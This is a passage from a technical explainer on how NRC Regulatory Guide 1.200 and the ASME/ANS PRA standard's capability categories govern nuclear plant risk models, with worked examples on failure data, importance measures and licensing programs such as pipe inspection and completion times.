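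A companion requirement, HR-G3, lists the factors the analyst must account for in the estimate. Suppose operators must open a valve by hand in a dark, hot room during a blackout. In Category I, the analyst considers how complex the response is, how much time the operators have and need, and how much stress they are under. Categories II and III both add the operators' training, the quality of their procedures, the clarity of the instruments, the heat and lighting, and whether they can reach the valve and have the right tools. An analyst working to Category I could therefore ignore the darkness, or the fact that nobody has ever practiced the task. In one change to all three categories, NRC staff specified that complexity includes noticing the problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the response.

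The LERF requirements cover what happens after core damage. One of them, LE-D1, requires an analysis of how much the containment building can withstand before it fails. Category I calls for a conservative analysis, in which the analyst may use studies of similar buildings or multiply the design pressure by a cautious factor. Category II calls for a realistic analysis of the significant threats to the containment and allows a conservative one for the others. Category III calls for a realistic analysis using plant-specific information, with no exemption for the less significant threats. The NRC had no objection to the wording.

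In an invented example, a containment has a design pressure of 50 pounds per square inch. A Category I analyst doubles this to get a failure pressure of 100, while a detailed structural analysis would put it at 130. If an accident raises the pressure to 115, the containment fails in the Category I model, which may add the whole accident to the LERF, but stays intact in the more realistic model. The simple method therefore overstates the risk here. The data requirement doesn't ensure that errors will be in that direction, because a generic failure rate can be too low for a particular plant as easily as too high.

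### A pump that fails more often than average

A hypothetical plant has two identical pumps, either of which can do the job. The industry average for this type of pump is 1 failure in 1,000 demands. At this plant, the pumps have failed 3 times in 800 demands.

Three failures in 800 demands are too few to justify replacing 0.001 with 3/800, or 0.00375. Even exactly average pumps would have about a 5% chance of failing three or more times in 800 demands. If the pumps had never failed, the same approach would give them a failure probability of zero. EPRI recommends Bayesian updating because reliable equipment produces few failures, and often none.

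An analyst can express the generic information as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a probability. The curve has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). Here α is 0.5 and β is 499.5, so the mean is 0.5/500 = 0.001. This starting point carries about as much weight as half a failure in 500 demands. To update it, the analyst adds the 3 failures to α and the 797 successes to β:

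(0.5 + 3) / (500 + 800) = 3.5 / 1,300 ≈ 0.0027

The new estimate falls between the industry average and the plant's own record. The failure probability for one pump rises by a factor of 2.7. If the two pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is the square of that probability, so it rises roughly sevenfold, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to about 7.2 × 10⁻⁶.

In Category I, the analyst can skip this calculation and keep the generic 0.001 unless something about the pumps is unique to the plant, such as their design or how they are run. In Category II, the analyst must bring in the plant's record if the pump failure is a significant basic event, meaning that its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. In Category III, the analyst must do so whether or not the failure is significant.

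The result depends heavily on the starting distribution. If the analyst had more confidence in the industry average and gave it the weight of 5 failures in 5,000 demands, the updated probability would be 8/5,800, or about 0.0014, and the chance of losing both pumps would less than double. DA-E2 requires the analyst to explain the choice, and reviewers can challenge it, but two models could both meet Category III and still differ by a factor of almost four in the chance of losing both pumps. EPRI advises analysts to look closely when plant data and generic data differ greatly, because the generic data may not suit the plant.

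The sevenfold increase also depends on two simplifications. The first is that the pumps fail independently. If 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps at once, a shared failure is far more likely than both pumps failing separately. The chance of losing both pumps then starts at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and rises by a factor of 2.8.

The other simplification is to multiply two averages together. The analyst has only one estimate for both pumps, so if it is too low for one, it is too low for the other. PRA specialists call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, devote an appendix to it. The correct average is the mean of *p*², which is larger than the square of the mean. For a beta distribution with *n* = α + β, it is:

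α(α + 1) / [*n*(*n* + 1)]

| | Generic estimate | After the update | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump fails | 0.001 | 0.0027 | 2.7 times |
| Both fail: independent, averages multiplied | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 times |
| Both fail: no shared causes, but allowing for the shared estimate | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 times |
| Both fail: 5% of failures have shared causes, averages multiplied | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 times |

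Supporting requirement QU-A3 covers the correlation. Category I requires only a point estimate of the CDF, so an analyst can just multiply the averages. Category II requires a mean that accounts for the correlation where it is significant, and Category III requires a full calculation. In this example, ignoring the correlation makes the generic estimate too low by a factor of three, which is a bigger difference than the update makes to the probability for a single pump.

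### The model decides what matters

An analyst working to Category II has to know which events are significant before deciding how carefully to estimate them, but can find out only by running the model with estimates already in it.

The two pumps show how this can go wrong. Suppose that, with the generic value, the loss of both pumps accounts for 0.08% of the CDF and the pumps matter nowhere else. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that they fail independently.

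| | With the generic value | With the updated value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance of each pump | 0.0008 | 0.0058 | 0.005 |
| Risk achievement worth of each pump | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2 |

The pumps fail both tests for significance when the analyst uses the generic value, so the analyst can leave the plant's poor record out of the model. They pass both with the updated value, which means Category II requires the update, but the analyst would have to do the update first to find that out.

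Risk achievement worth does not help in this case. It hardly depends on the probability of the event in question, so an analyst who badly underestimates how often one pump fails will still get about the right answer for what happens if it does. But that answer also depends on the other pump's failure probability, which comes from the same generic source.

In the example, the correct value raises the plant's CDF by only half a percent, and misjudging one such pump would change few decisions. The error would be more serious if poor maintenance had made dozens of components worse than average, since each could stay below the thresholds for the same reason.

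It could also matter in a particular application. If the licensee wants more time to repair one pump, the plant will depend on the other one in the meantime, and the added risk is 2.7 times as large with the updated value as with the generic one. The NRC's guide covers such cases with a different test for applications, under which a contributor is significant if considering it affects the decision, whatever its share of the base PRA's total.

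The circularity does less harm in human reliability analysis, where the provisional values are deliberately high. An operator error with an exaggerated probability will look more important than it is, so the analyst is likely to study it in detail. But high values also inflate the total CDF, against which analysts measure the importance of other events. If screening values double the estimated CDF, an event with a true Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.006 appears to have an importance of only 0.003 and no longer passes that test. The NRC cautioned that conservative assumptions can bias importance measures in this way when analysts combine results from several hazard groups.

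Analysts can reduce the problem by running the model, refining whatever looks significant, and running it again until the list of significant items stops changing. NRC staff insisted on this in the fire requirements. A note in the standard had described one Category II requirement, on choosing which equipment to include, as a starting point that later rounds of analysis would complete. The staff replied that the requirement should describe the finished model, which must include the equipment that matters to fire risk.

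Repeating the analysis would not necessarily correct the results for the two pumps, because nothing in the first run marks them for refinement. Someone would have to compare the plant's failure records with the generic values for all the pumps, including the apparently unimportant ones, and that is part of the work Category II is meant to avoid. Repeating the analysis also cannot find something the model omits, like the support-system component in Mario Bonaca's example, because an event that is not in the model has no calculated importance.

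## How Regulatory Guide 1.200 tied categories to licensing decisions from 2004

ASME's 2002 standard graded the parts of a model but did not specify what the NRC would accept from a licensee. The NRC began to specify this in February 2004, when it issued Regulatory Guide 1.200 for trial use. Comments on the guide's 2002 draft had been favorable, but NRC staff thought the best way to settle the remaining technical issues was to test the guide on real applications. They stated that the trial version set no final position. This left them free to change it without triggering the backfit rule, which restricts new requirements for licensed plants.

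Five trial applications followed. ASME amended its standard in December 2005, partly because of the trials and the NRC staff's objections. The NRC used the lessons from the trials in Revision 1 of the guide, issued in January 2007. Revision 2, issued in March 2009, endorsed the combined ASME/ANS standard and so also covered fires, earthquakes, high winds and external floods.

### What a licensee gets for meeting the standard

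Under the guide, NRC staff will not review a licensee's model in depth if independent peer reviewers have compared the relevant parts with the endorsed standard and the licensee has dealt with the problems they found. The staff will concentrate on the key assumptions and on any weak areas the reviewers identified that matter to the application. They can still audit the model, so the licensee has to keep complete records.

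The bargain covered "the PRA" in 2004, but in 2007 the staff narrowed it to "the base PRA", which left them free to examine how a licensee had adapted its model to a particular decision. Revision 3 of the guide (NRC) contains the same bargain.

The licensee has to meet the standard as the NRC has amended it. For Revision 2 of the guide, the NRC staff reviewed each requirement in the standard and either had no objection, clarified its wording, or accepted it only with a correction to its technical content. They took no position on the handbooks and papers that the standard cites, so a licensee can't assume that the staff will accept a method just because the standard refers to it.

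The trial version allowed a licensee to rely on either the ASME standard or the older industry peer review program. By 2007, the staff expected reviewers to use the endorsed standard, and a licensee whose reviewers had used other criteria had to account for the differences.

### The phased plan for PRA quality

In 2003, when the guide was still a draft, NRC's *Regulatory Decisionmaking and PRA Quality* put a broader proposal to the Commission. It argued that staff and licensees needed a clearer definition of acceptable quality, and that phasing in the requirements would make decisions more predictable. The Commission agreed in December 2003 and told the staff to write a plan. It expected that "the more operational flexibility sought by licensees", the better their models would have to be (NRC, 2003). Parry (2004) circulated a first version, *Draft Plan for Implementation of the Commission's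 Phased Approach to PRA Quality*, in March 2004.

Broadly, Phase 1 was existing practice, in which licensees used whatever models and guidance they had. Phase 2 would have standards for the risks most important to each type of application. Phase 3 would have one framework for all the applications that the NRC then expected. The Commission approved the plan on October 6, 2004. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2004) records that once the Phase 3 guidance was in place, the NRC would still accept Phase 2 applications but not Phase 1 applications. Licensees therefore knew that they could keep using their current models only for a while.

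The plan influenced how the guide treats hazards that a model leaves out. In 2004, the staff said that decision-makers had to allow for such gaps, for example by limiting the plant change to what the model covered, or by using a bounding argument, which shows that the missing risk can't exceed some tolerable amount. Revision 2 kept these options but added that licensees should quantify every contributor to risk unless they could show it was insignificant to the decision.

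### Is conformity enough?

The ACRS had insisted in 2000 that meeting the standard should not by itself be enough for NRC acceptance. Revision 2 appears to reverse this position, because under it the staff consider a model adequate to support the application if the relevant parts comply with the standard as amended.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because the guide separates two questions about a model. The first is whether the analysts did the work correctly, and conformity to the standard is enough to show that, apart from a possible audit. The second is whether their assumptions and approximations suit the decision. The staff acknowledged that the standard leaves analysts some freedom, so two teams can make different assumptions about the same plant and both conform.

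For this reason, the licensee has to identify its key assumptions for each application. An assumption is key if a reasonable alternative would give different results. One example is the assumption that the steam-driven pump stops when its batteries run out. A licensee that relies on it has to tell the NRC, report what the peer reviewers thought of it, and use it to decide which sensitivity studies to run. In a sensitivity study, the analyst varies an input or assumption to see how much the results change.

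The staff also thought the standard's description of peer review could make it sound like an audit against a list of requirements, so they added that reviewers must assess whether the assumptions are appropriate.

This answers much of the committee's concern. The staff stopped routinely checking the base model but still reviewed the choices most likely to change the answer. Its weakness is that the licensee draws up the list of key assumptions, and analysts can list only the assumptions they know they have made. Nobody would have listed the support-system component in Mario Bonaca's example, because nobody knew that it mattered. Only a peer reviewer or an auditor who knew the plant well would be likely to catch it.

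### From a plant change to a list of requirements

The procedure in Revision 2 starts with the change the licensee wants to make, which in the earlier example is a longer permitted repair time for its diesel generators.

1. **Define the change.** The licensee describes which equipment, operator actions and plant characteristics the change affects, and how. Here, each diesel will be out of service more often.
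2. **Map it to the model.** The licensee finds the events that represent the diesels being unavailable, then every other event that appears in the same accident sequences. This brings in the loss of the grid and the failure of the steam-driven pump.
3. **Choose the results and the scope.** The licensee identifies the numbers it will compare with the NRC's guidelines, in this case the increases in CDF and LERF, and the hazard groups and operating states that they have to cover.
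4. **Decide the categories.** For each relevant part of the model, the licensee decides which category the application needs for each supporting requirement. NRC staff rewrote a box in the standard's flowchart to make clear that this decision comes requirement by requirement.
5. **Compare with the peer review.** The licensee checks the categories that the reviewers assigned, and any findings against those parts of the model.
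6. **Deal with the gaps.** The licensee can upgrade the model, add a separate analysis, or show that the gap does not matter to the decision.

The application to the NRC then has to account for every remaining gap. The licensee lists permanent plant changes that the model does not yet reflect, requirements it has not met, and parts of the model that fall below the category it considers necessary. It also explains how it resolved each relevant finding. The guide calls for a sensitivity study wherever the licensee argues that an unmet requirement or unresolved finding makes no difference. The study has to show that the accident sequences or contributors significant to the decision "remained the same".

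That test could miss a change in the risk estimate that matters under the NRC's guidelines. Suppose the peer reviewers find that the licensee used a generic failure rate for the steam-driven pump where Category II calls for plant data. The licensee reruns the model with the pump failing 6 times in 100 instead of 5. The blackout sequence and the equipment that contributes to it are still the significant items, so the list has not changed. But the increase in CDF now passes 10⁻⁶ per year, as in the earlier calculation, and the request moves into a stricter row of the guidelines. A careful reviewer could object because the guide also says that the change must not affect the significant items "adversely", but a licensee who checked only whether the list had changed would see no problem.

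### How peer reviewers assign categories and record findings

Revision 2 bars anyone who has worked on a model from reviewing it. Reviewers must have performed, not just reviewed, the kind of analysis they are judging, and must know the specific methods used. The team as a whole needs expertise in every technical element and knowledge of the plant's design and operation.

The reviewers compare the model with each supporting requirement. If a requirement differs by category, they decide which category the analysis reaches. If it is the same in all three, they record only whether the model meets it. The standard said reviewers need not check every aspect of a model against every requirement. NRC staff worried that teams might take this as permission to skip some requirements, so they added that reviewers must examine enough of the model to agree on an assessment of each applicable requirement,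 and must list the requirements they reviewed.

Under the trial version's general rule, a model met a requirement if there was "clear evidence of an intent to meet" it. Revision 1 kept that sentence and Revision 2 dropped it, but all three versions treat isolated mistakes more leniently than systematic failures. For example, analysts must write down what counts as part of each component, such as whether a pump includes its circuit breaker. The model still meets this requirement if they forgot to do so for two pumps, but not if they never defined these boundaries.

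Peer reviewers usually write a finding when a model fails a requirement or falls short of Category II, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a review of EPRI guidance on pipe inspections. They may also write one for an individual error, or because the records don't show clearly what the analysts did. If a technical evaluation is missing, the licensee has to perform and document it, compare it with the requirement, and identify the category it reaches. If only the records are unclear, the licensee has to explain and document the method before anyone can assign a category.

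A peer review also goes out of date. Under Revision 2, it has to take account of changes to the model and the standard since the last review. Routine updates don't need a new outside review, but upgrades do. The standard counted adopting a method new to that model as an upgrade, but its wording seemed to exclude methods the analysts had invented themselves. NRC staff reversed this, so these count too. According to the NRC, the industry's current guidance, NEI 17-07, combines several earlier peer review guides and includes a procedure for closing findings.

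### Which category does a decision need?

In Revision 2, the NRC staff wrote that they expected Category II to be "adequate for the majority of applications". They added that Category I might be sufficient for some requirements and that some applications might need Category III for specific requirements, but they did not identify those applications or requirements. They also wrote that the base PRA's level of detail should generally be consistent with current good practice, which they equated with Category II.

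The guide refers licensees to other regulatory guides for particular applications. These identify the results a licensee needs from its model, but they don't name a category for each of the several hundred supporting requirements. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the model's quality need only be commensurate with the application. A licensee that thought Category I was enough for a particular requirement therefore had to justify that choice itself, whereas the staff had already generally approved Category II.

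### A real application: choosing which pipe welds to inspect

EPRI worked out such arguments for one widespread application. NRC regulations require plants to inspect piping welds for flaws according to Section XI of ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. A licensee can ask to use risk results instead to choose the number and location of inspections. Larsen (2009), in *Report Transmittal*, sent the NRC an EPRI report on the models licensees used for this purpose. Of 103 US reactors, 68 had used EPRI's methods alone to set up a risk-based inspection program, and only 10 had no such program. Since every future request would have to address Regulatory Guide 1.200, EPRI went through the standard once on behalf of all licensees.

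The change in this case is to inspect fewer or different welds. If inspectors miss a flaw, the pipe may break. The break can start an accident, and the escaping water can disable other equipment. The relevant parts of the model are therefore those that cover the probability of core damage after a given break, the reliability of the backup systems, and the conditions for a large early release. The study of internal floods is often relevant too.

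EPRI proposed to address fires and earthquakes with arguments instead of calculations, and NRC staff agreed. Fires rarely threaten pipes in ways that other accidents do not. For earthquakes, the staff relied on an earlier NRC study. At most sites, an earthquake expected more often than about once in 100,000 years would break a pipe only if the pipe already had a large flaw, such as one more than 30% of the way through the wall and extending 145 degrees around the pipe. The inspection program already directs inspectors to places where flaws can grow. A much stronger earthquake would break sound pipes too, so including such earthquakes in the analysis could send inspectors to the wrong welds.

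EPRI then assigned a category to each supporting requirement for internal events and internal floods. It did this for two methods of choosing welds, a traditional one and a streamlined one that relies more on the plant's existing flood study. The table gives the totals from the 2008 report.

| What the application needs | Traditional method | Streamlined method |
|---|---|---|
| Model must meet the requirement, which is the same in all categories | 197 | 197 |
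| Model need not meet the requirement | 23 | 23 |
| Category I | 70 | 69 |
| The shared column for Categories I and II | 13 | 13 |
| Category II | 3 | 4 |
| The shared column for Categories II and III | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 307 | 307 |

Under the traditional method, that leaves 87 requirements that a model had to meet and for which the category mattered. EPRI chose the lowest available column for 83 of them, including DA-D1 on failure data and HR-G1 and HR-G3 on operator errors. When choosing welds, a licensee could therefore keep the generic failure rate for the two pumps in the earlier example and ignore the darkness in the room where operators have to open a valve.

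EPRI noted that lower categories, such as Category I, usually overstate risk, but that the requirement on flood damage that NRC staff had amended was an exception. It assigned that requirement to Category II.

### The NRC's answer to EPRI

EPRI updated its report in July 2010 (report 1021467) and sent further clarifications in 2011. In their evaluation, the NRC staff identified five general reasons EPRI had given for accepting less than Category II.

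| EPRI's reason | The staff's response |
|---|---|
| Pessimism in the model can only add inspections | Accepted, because the methods compare each scenario's risk with fixed values, so exaggerating one scenario does not hide another |
| The flood analysis makes up for the weakness | Accepted, because analysts must trace every flood and the equipment it disables anyway |
| The feature does not affect the results used to choose welds | Accepted |
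| The methods sort pipes by orders of magnitude | Accepted, because small changes in the inputs should not change the program much |
| Category I can identify the importance of systems and trains | Rejected as vague, and as concerning precision more than accuracy |

EPRI's rejected reason came almost word for word from the standard's definition of Category I. EPRI had in effect argued that Category I was good enough because the application needed only what Category I provides. The staff wanted to know how better analysis would affect the results. That question is more useful because a coarse model can produce a clear but wrong ranking of systems.

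Even without this argument, the staff sometimes kept the same category. For one requirement, they kept Category I because its definition of core damage is generally conservative. For another, on failures with shared causes, they reasoned that anything the analysts had left out would be too small to affect a ranking based on orders of magnitude.

The staff raised two requirements to Category II. Both concern the calculations behind success criteria, such as how many pumps a plant needs to cool the core. For one, EPRI would have accepted generic heat and flow calculations. For the other, it would have accepted an expert panel's opinion even where better information was available. The diesel example shows why the staff were stricter. The chance of not having enough power is 0.002 if one diesel is enough, but about 0.06, or 30 times as high, if the plant needs both. An error of that size can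 easily move a pipe into a different risk group.

The staff's general acceptance does not address a weakness in the argument from orders of magnitude. Suppose a method sets a threshold at a core damage probability of 1 in 10,000 after a pipe break. If a pipe's true value is 1.2 in 10,000, a generic failure rate that is slightly too low could produce an estimate of 0.9 in 10,000 and put the pipe below the threshold. Such cases should be uncommon, and licensees update their programs as they gain experience. But the assurance that pessimistic estimates only add inspections does not apply here, because the generic value is too optimistic.

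EPRI and the staff also disagreed about unresolved findings. Wilmshurst (2011), in *Additional Clarification with Respect to EPRI Report*, proposed wording that would let a model count as meeting a requirement despite a finding about its documentation, if the licensee recorded why the finding would not affect the inspection program. The staff deleted this wording. They said such an argument might be acceptable, but the licensee would have to submit it for review first. A licensee that wanted to rely on the approved report had to address all the relevant findings.

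In return, a licensee whose model met the categories in the approved report could cite it, and NRC staff did not have to review the model's adequacy again. This arrangement required EPRI to justify hundreds of individual choices and the NRC to check them, which made sense because dozens of plants wanted to do the same thing. A single plant with an unusual request would have had to justify its choices alone or aim for Category II throughout.

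### The IAEA's alternative

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) addressed the same problem without ranked categories. In a 2006 technical document on the quality of PRAs for applications, it divided the desirable features of a model into general and special attributes. General attributes describe a sound base model and apply whatever its use. Special attributes add capabilities that certain applications need but a sound base model may lack.

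Under the American scheme, a licensee asks how rigorous each piece of work has to be, and the answer may be less than current good practice. Under the IAEA's scheme, the licensee starts from a common base and asks what to add. The IAEA's approach is simpler to explain and makes it harder to present a minimal model as adequate, but it has no counterpart to Category I. A licensee with a modest application, such as choosing which welds to inspect, would presumably have to argue for exceptions to the general attributes, whereas the American standard provides a lower category to cite.

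### Where endorsement has legal force

Existing plants use the PRA standard voluntarily, but an NRC rule requires a PRA from companies with a combined license, which covers both building and operating a reactor.

According to the NRC staff's evaluation of EPRI's report, the rule, 10 CFR 50.71(h), requires the license holder to have a Level 1 and Level 2 PRA by the scheduled date for first loading fuel. The PRA must cover all initiating events and operating modes for which NRC-endorsed standards existed one year before that date. The holder must then maintain the PRA and upgrade it every four years until the plant permanently closes. Each upgrade must cover the events and modes that the endorsed standards covered one year before the upgrade.

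The NRC's endorsement therefore has a legal effect here that it lacks for older plants. When the agency endorses a standard for another hazard or operating mode, it expands what these license holders must model without amending the rule. The rule does not require a model of accidents during shutdown until the NRC endorses a standard for them, and in March 2025 the NRC was still waiting for ASME and ANS to finish one. The rule governs which events and modes the model must cover but sets no capability category.

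In November 2016, the NRC named a category for an earlier stage, in guidance for companies applying for a combined license or for certification of a reactor design. The guidance used Category I as the level for the applicable supporting requirements and explained how to adjust requirements where needed for a plant that did not yet exist.

In the pipe inspection report, EPRI identified 75 supporting requirements that a new plant might not be able to meet fully before it had some operating experience. The application did not need 6 of these, and another 17 called for no plant-specific information at the category EPRI had chosen. A plant could fully meet 28 by the time it first loaded fuel, and the remaining 24 by the end of its first inspection period. The NRC staff accepted generic data in some areas at first, because inspections are spread over ten years and a licensee could still add welds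 to its inspections once it had records of its own.

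## Whether Category II became the required level in practice

In 2009, NRC staff wrote that Category II should be adequate for most applications, but they did not require it. Whether it became a requirement anyway depends on what "required" means. It could mean that the law obliges licensees to reach Category II, that the guidance for a licensing program sets it as the expected level for everyone who joins, or that reviewers treat it as normal and ask licensees to explain anything lower.

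Most of the evidence comes from programs in which a licensee uses its PRA to relax a fixed rule. *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody, 2020), an NRC staff briefing for the ACRS, ranks five of these programs by how heavily they rely on the PRA. The table lists them from least to most reliant.

| Program | What the licensee can do | Level expected of the model |
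|---|---|---|
| Pipe inspection | Choose which welds to inspect | The lowest available column for most requirements |
| Equipment categorization (10 CFR 50.69) | Apply lighter rules to less important equipment | Generally Category II |
| Surveillance frequencies (NEI 04-10) | Decide how often to test safety equipment | Category II, with sensitivity studies for shortfalls |
| Fire protection (NFPA 805) | Use fire risk estimates in place of some older fire rules | Generally Category II |
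| Completion times (NEI 06-09) | Calculate how long the plant can run with equipment out of service | Category II, with explanations for shortfalls |

These programs are not a representative sample of licensing decisions. For surveillance frequencies and completion times, the main evidence is the NRC's model safety evaluations, which are templates that the staff fill in for each plant. The templates show what the staff expected and how they meant to handle exceptions, but not how many requirements a plant met only at Category I or how often the staff asked for more. Finding that out would require a count across the individual plant evaluations.

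### No regulation sets a category

*Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the third revision of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200, addresses the legal question. The PRA standard often uses words like "requirement", and NRC staff repeated them when they endorsed it. The staff explained that they did not mean to create a regulatory requirement or to suggest that the standard was the only way to satisfy the law.

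Some regulations do require a PRA. Companies applying for a reactor design certification or a combined license must describe their PRA and its results. A combined license holder must upgrade its PRA to cover all operating modes and all initiating events by the time it applies for renewal. None of these rules sets a capability category.

Existing plants also join the programs in the table by choice. For example, NRC staff describe 10 CFR 50.69 as a voluntary alternative to other rules, including those on quality assurance and event reports. NRC guidance presents NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association, as an alternative to older fire protection requirements.

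But a licensee that joins a program takes on legal duties. Each plant's license includes technical specifications, which set, among other things, how often the licensee must test equipment and how long the plant can run with broken equipment. In December 2008, the NRC published a draft model application for the surveillance program in which each licensee would separately commit to following the industry's method, NEI 04-10. An industry task force objected that the commitment was unnecessary because the technical specifications would already make the method legally binding. The staff agreed and deleted the commitment, according to the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Technical Specification Improvement To Relocate Surveillance Frequencies* (2009).

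NEI 04-10 requires a sensitivity study for any departure from Category II that the licensee has identified. The law therefore requires a licensee in this program to find out how a Category I element affects its results, but does not require the licensee to upgrade the element.

The completion time program comes closer to a legal requirement. *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505* (Cusumano, 2018) gives license wording that requires the licensee to implement the program "in accordance with NEI 06-09-A". The "A" marks an edition in which NEI reprinted its guidance with the NRC's May 2007 evaluation. According to a later NRC template, the NRC staff directed in that evaluation that all supporting requirements conform to Category II.

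This does not establish that Category II is a license requirement for these plants, for two reasons. NEI did not mark up its text to show what the NRC's conditions changed, so the edition contains both the original guidance and the conditions on it. In its templates for the program, the NRC also tells the staff to consider shortfalls individually, which would make little sense if every shortfall violated the license.

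The same license wording also cites Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 1.200 by number, so part of a voluntary guide becomes binding on any plant that joins. After the NRC issued Revision 3, the license still cited Revision 2. NRC staff later evaluated a proposal to change the citation.

Category II is therefore not a general legal requirement. A license includes it only when the licensee asks for a particular kind of flexibility, and even then the license allows exceptions.

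### Surveillance frequencies: Category II as a yardstick

Nuclear plants keep much of their safety equipment on standby and test it regularly to check that it works. The intervals between tests came mainly from engineering judgment, operating experience and manufacturers' recommendations. Under the surveillance program, the licensee moves most of these intervals out of its technical specifications and can then change them itself, using its PRA alongside other evidence.

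The NRC applied the limits from Regulatory Guide 1.174. Each change must add less than 10⁻⁶ per year to the core damage frequency and less than 10⁻⁷ per year to the large early release frequency. All the changes together must meet the guide's conditions for increases up to ten times as large.

In the template, NRC staff wrote that Category II "is applied as the standard", but they did not reject a model that fell short of it. The licensee has to run sensitivity studies to see whether each shortfall affects a proposed reduction in testing. If it might, the licensee considers a different test interval.

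Suppose the licensee wants to test the pump with the above-average failure rate every three months instead of every month. The method assumes that an idle pump breaks down at a constant rate, so a longer interval gives it proportionally more time to fail unnoticed. Starting the pump also causes some failures, and the interval doesn't affect those. If the licensee's data can't separate the two kinds of failure, the licensee must assume that the longer interval affects both, which triples the pump's whole failure probability.

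| | With the generic value | With the plant's record |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, monthly tests | 0.001 | 0.0027 |
| Failure probability, tests every three months | 0.003 | 0.0081 |
| Increase in CDF per year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first figure in the bottom row is invented, and the second is calculated from it, assuming the CDF rises in proportion to the pump's failure probability. The change passes with the generic value, which Category I allows, but exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁶ with the plant's record. The licensee could still double the interval to two months, which would add half as much risk as tripling it, or about 6.7 × 10⁻⁷.

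The licensee has followed the rules here without raising its base PRA to Category II, but it still had to do the Category II calculation to get a number for the sensitivity study. It could have avoided that by using a deliberately pessimistic failure probability, but it might then have lost a longer test interval that the plant's real record would have supported. Staying at Category I saves little work when the shortfall concerns equipment that the licensee wants to test less often, and more when it is in a part of the model that few changes affect.

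### Completion times: the nearest thing to a requirement

"Completion time" is the official name for the permitted repair time in the diesel generator example. It is traditionally fixed, for example at seven days, and a licensee that misses it usually has to shut the reactor down. A licensee in the completion time program can calculate a longer time, up to 30 days, from the plant's actual condition.

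The calculation starts with how much the unavailable equipment raises the CDF. The licensee can keep running the plant until the added probability of core damage reaches 10⁻⁵, or until the added probability of a large early release reaches 10⁻⁶. It must take precautions, such as postponing other risky work, if it expects to exceed a tenth of either limit. In its earlier template for the program, the NRC also prohibited any configuration with a CDF above 10⁻³ per year.

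Take the blackout sequence again, with the same failure probabilities as before. The table considers this sequence alone and ignores the LERF.

| Equipment out of service | Frequency of the sequence, per year | Time to add 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| One diesel | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 93 days, cut to the maximum of 30 |
| One diesel and the steam-driven pump | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 days |

In the last row, the precautions are due after about ten hours. The result also depends heavily on the remaining diesel's failure probability. If the plant's own records put that probability at 0.04 instead of 0.03, the frequency would be 1.1 × 10⁻³ per year and the program would not allow the configuration. With a generic 0.03, which Category I usually allows, the licensee would believe it had more than four days.

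These limits on added risk match the ones that the industry already used to manage maintenance on running plants. ASME's drafters had listed risk assessment before maintenance as a Category I application in 2000, yet the NRC insisted on Category II for the newer program. The calculation is much the same in both programs, but under the maintenance rule it adds a check to the fixed completion times, while under the newer program it replaces them, up to the 30-day maximum. The NRC's insistence on Category II fits the principle that the decision determines how good the model must be. It also supports the ACRS members who had found the drafters' example too lenient.

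NRC staff changed how they described the required level. In the earlier template, they found that the plant's models "adequately conform" to Category II. In November 2016, they suspended their approval of the industry proposal behind that template because, as Cusumano explains, the proposal did not properly reflect the precautions and limits on the use of NEI's guidance. In his draft replacement of May 2018, Cusumano dropped the finding and told staff to discuss the plant's categories and contrast them with the 2007 direction. In the revised template, staff find that the models "conform sufficiently" to the standard "at an appropriate capability category".

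The practice may have changed less than the wording, despite the apparent retreat from Category II. Under both the earlier template and the revised one, the staff must compare each model with Category II and decide whether any shortfall is acceptable for the program. The staff had also suspended the original proposal for being too loose, so it would be odd for them to then lower the level. More likely, they corrected a sentence that had never fitted plants with accepted exceptions.

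The program guidance therefore set Category II as the expected level, and for completion times this applied to the whole model. But a licensee could join the program with some requirements below that level if the staff accepted its reasons. It could also promise to resolve an issue before using the program. Under the template, the staff should then consider making that promise a license condition.

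### Fire protection and equipment categorization: limits on methods

The general expectation of Category II in Regulatory Guide 1.200 applies to the other two programs, but the NRC's license conditions for them cover the licensee's models and methods rather than categories.

Licensees can sort their equipment with the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), which the NRC endorsed. At Peach Bottom Unit 2, NRC staff approved using PRA models to place equipment in four classes. The class depends on whether the equipment is safety-related, which is the traditional distinction, and whether it is found to be significant to safety, which is a newer one.

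The fire protection condition for Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 lets the licensee make some changes without prior NRC approval, for example changes that clearly reduce risk and preserve defense in depth and safety margins. The licensee's risk assessment methods must be acceptable to the NRC. They can be methods used in the peer-reviewed fire model, methods the NRC has approved, or methods the licensee shows will put an upper limit on the risk.

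Fire protection also raised a problem that the capability categories could not solve, because analysts were developing new methods for estimating fire risk and the 2009 standard had no requirements for judging them. According to Gilbertson and colleagues, this gap made the staff's reviews of NFPA 805 applications inefficient and reduced the staff's confidence that peer reviewers could assess such methods adequately. The staff could therefore doubt the method behind a model's most important numbers even after a peer review had confirmed that the model met Category II.

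NRC staff were particularly concerned about completion times, where a licensee makes decisions from its model without asking them each time. They added a license condition requiring the NRC's prior approval for methods it had not already accepted, but did not demand Category III. Owners of pressurized water reactors wrote 6 high-level and 21 supporting requirements for newly developed methods, which the staff endorsed in Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200.

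### Who has to explain

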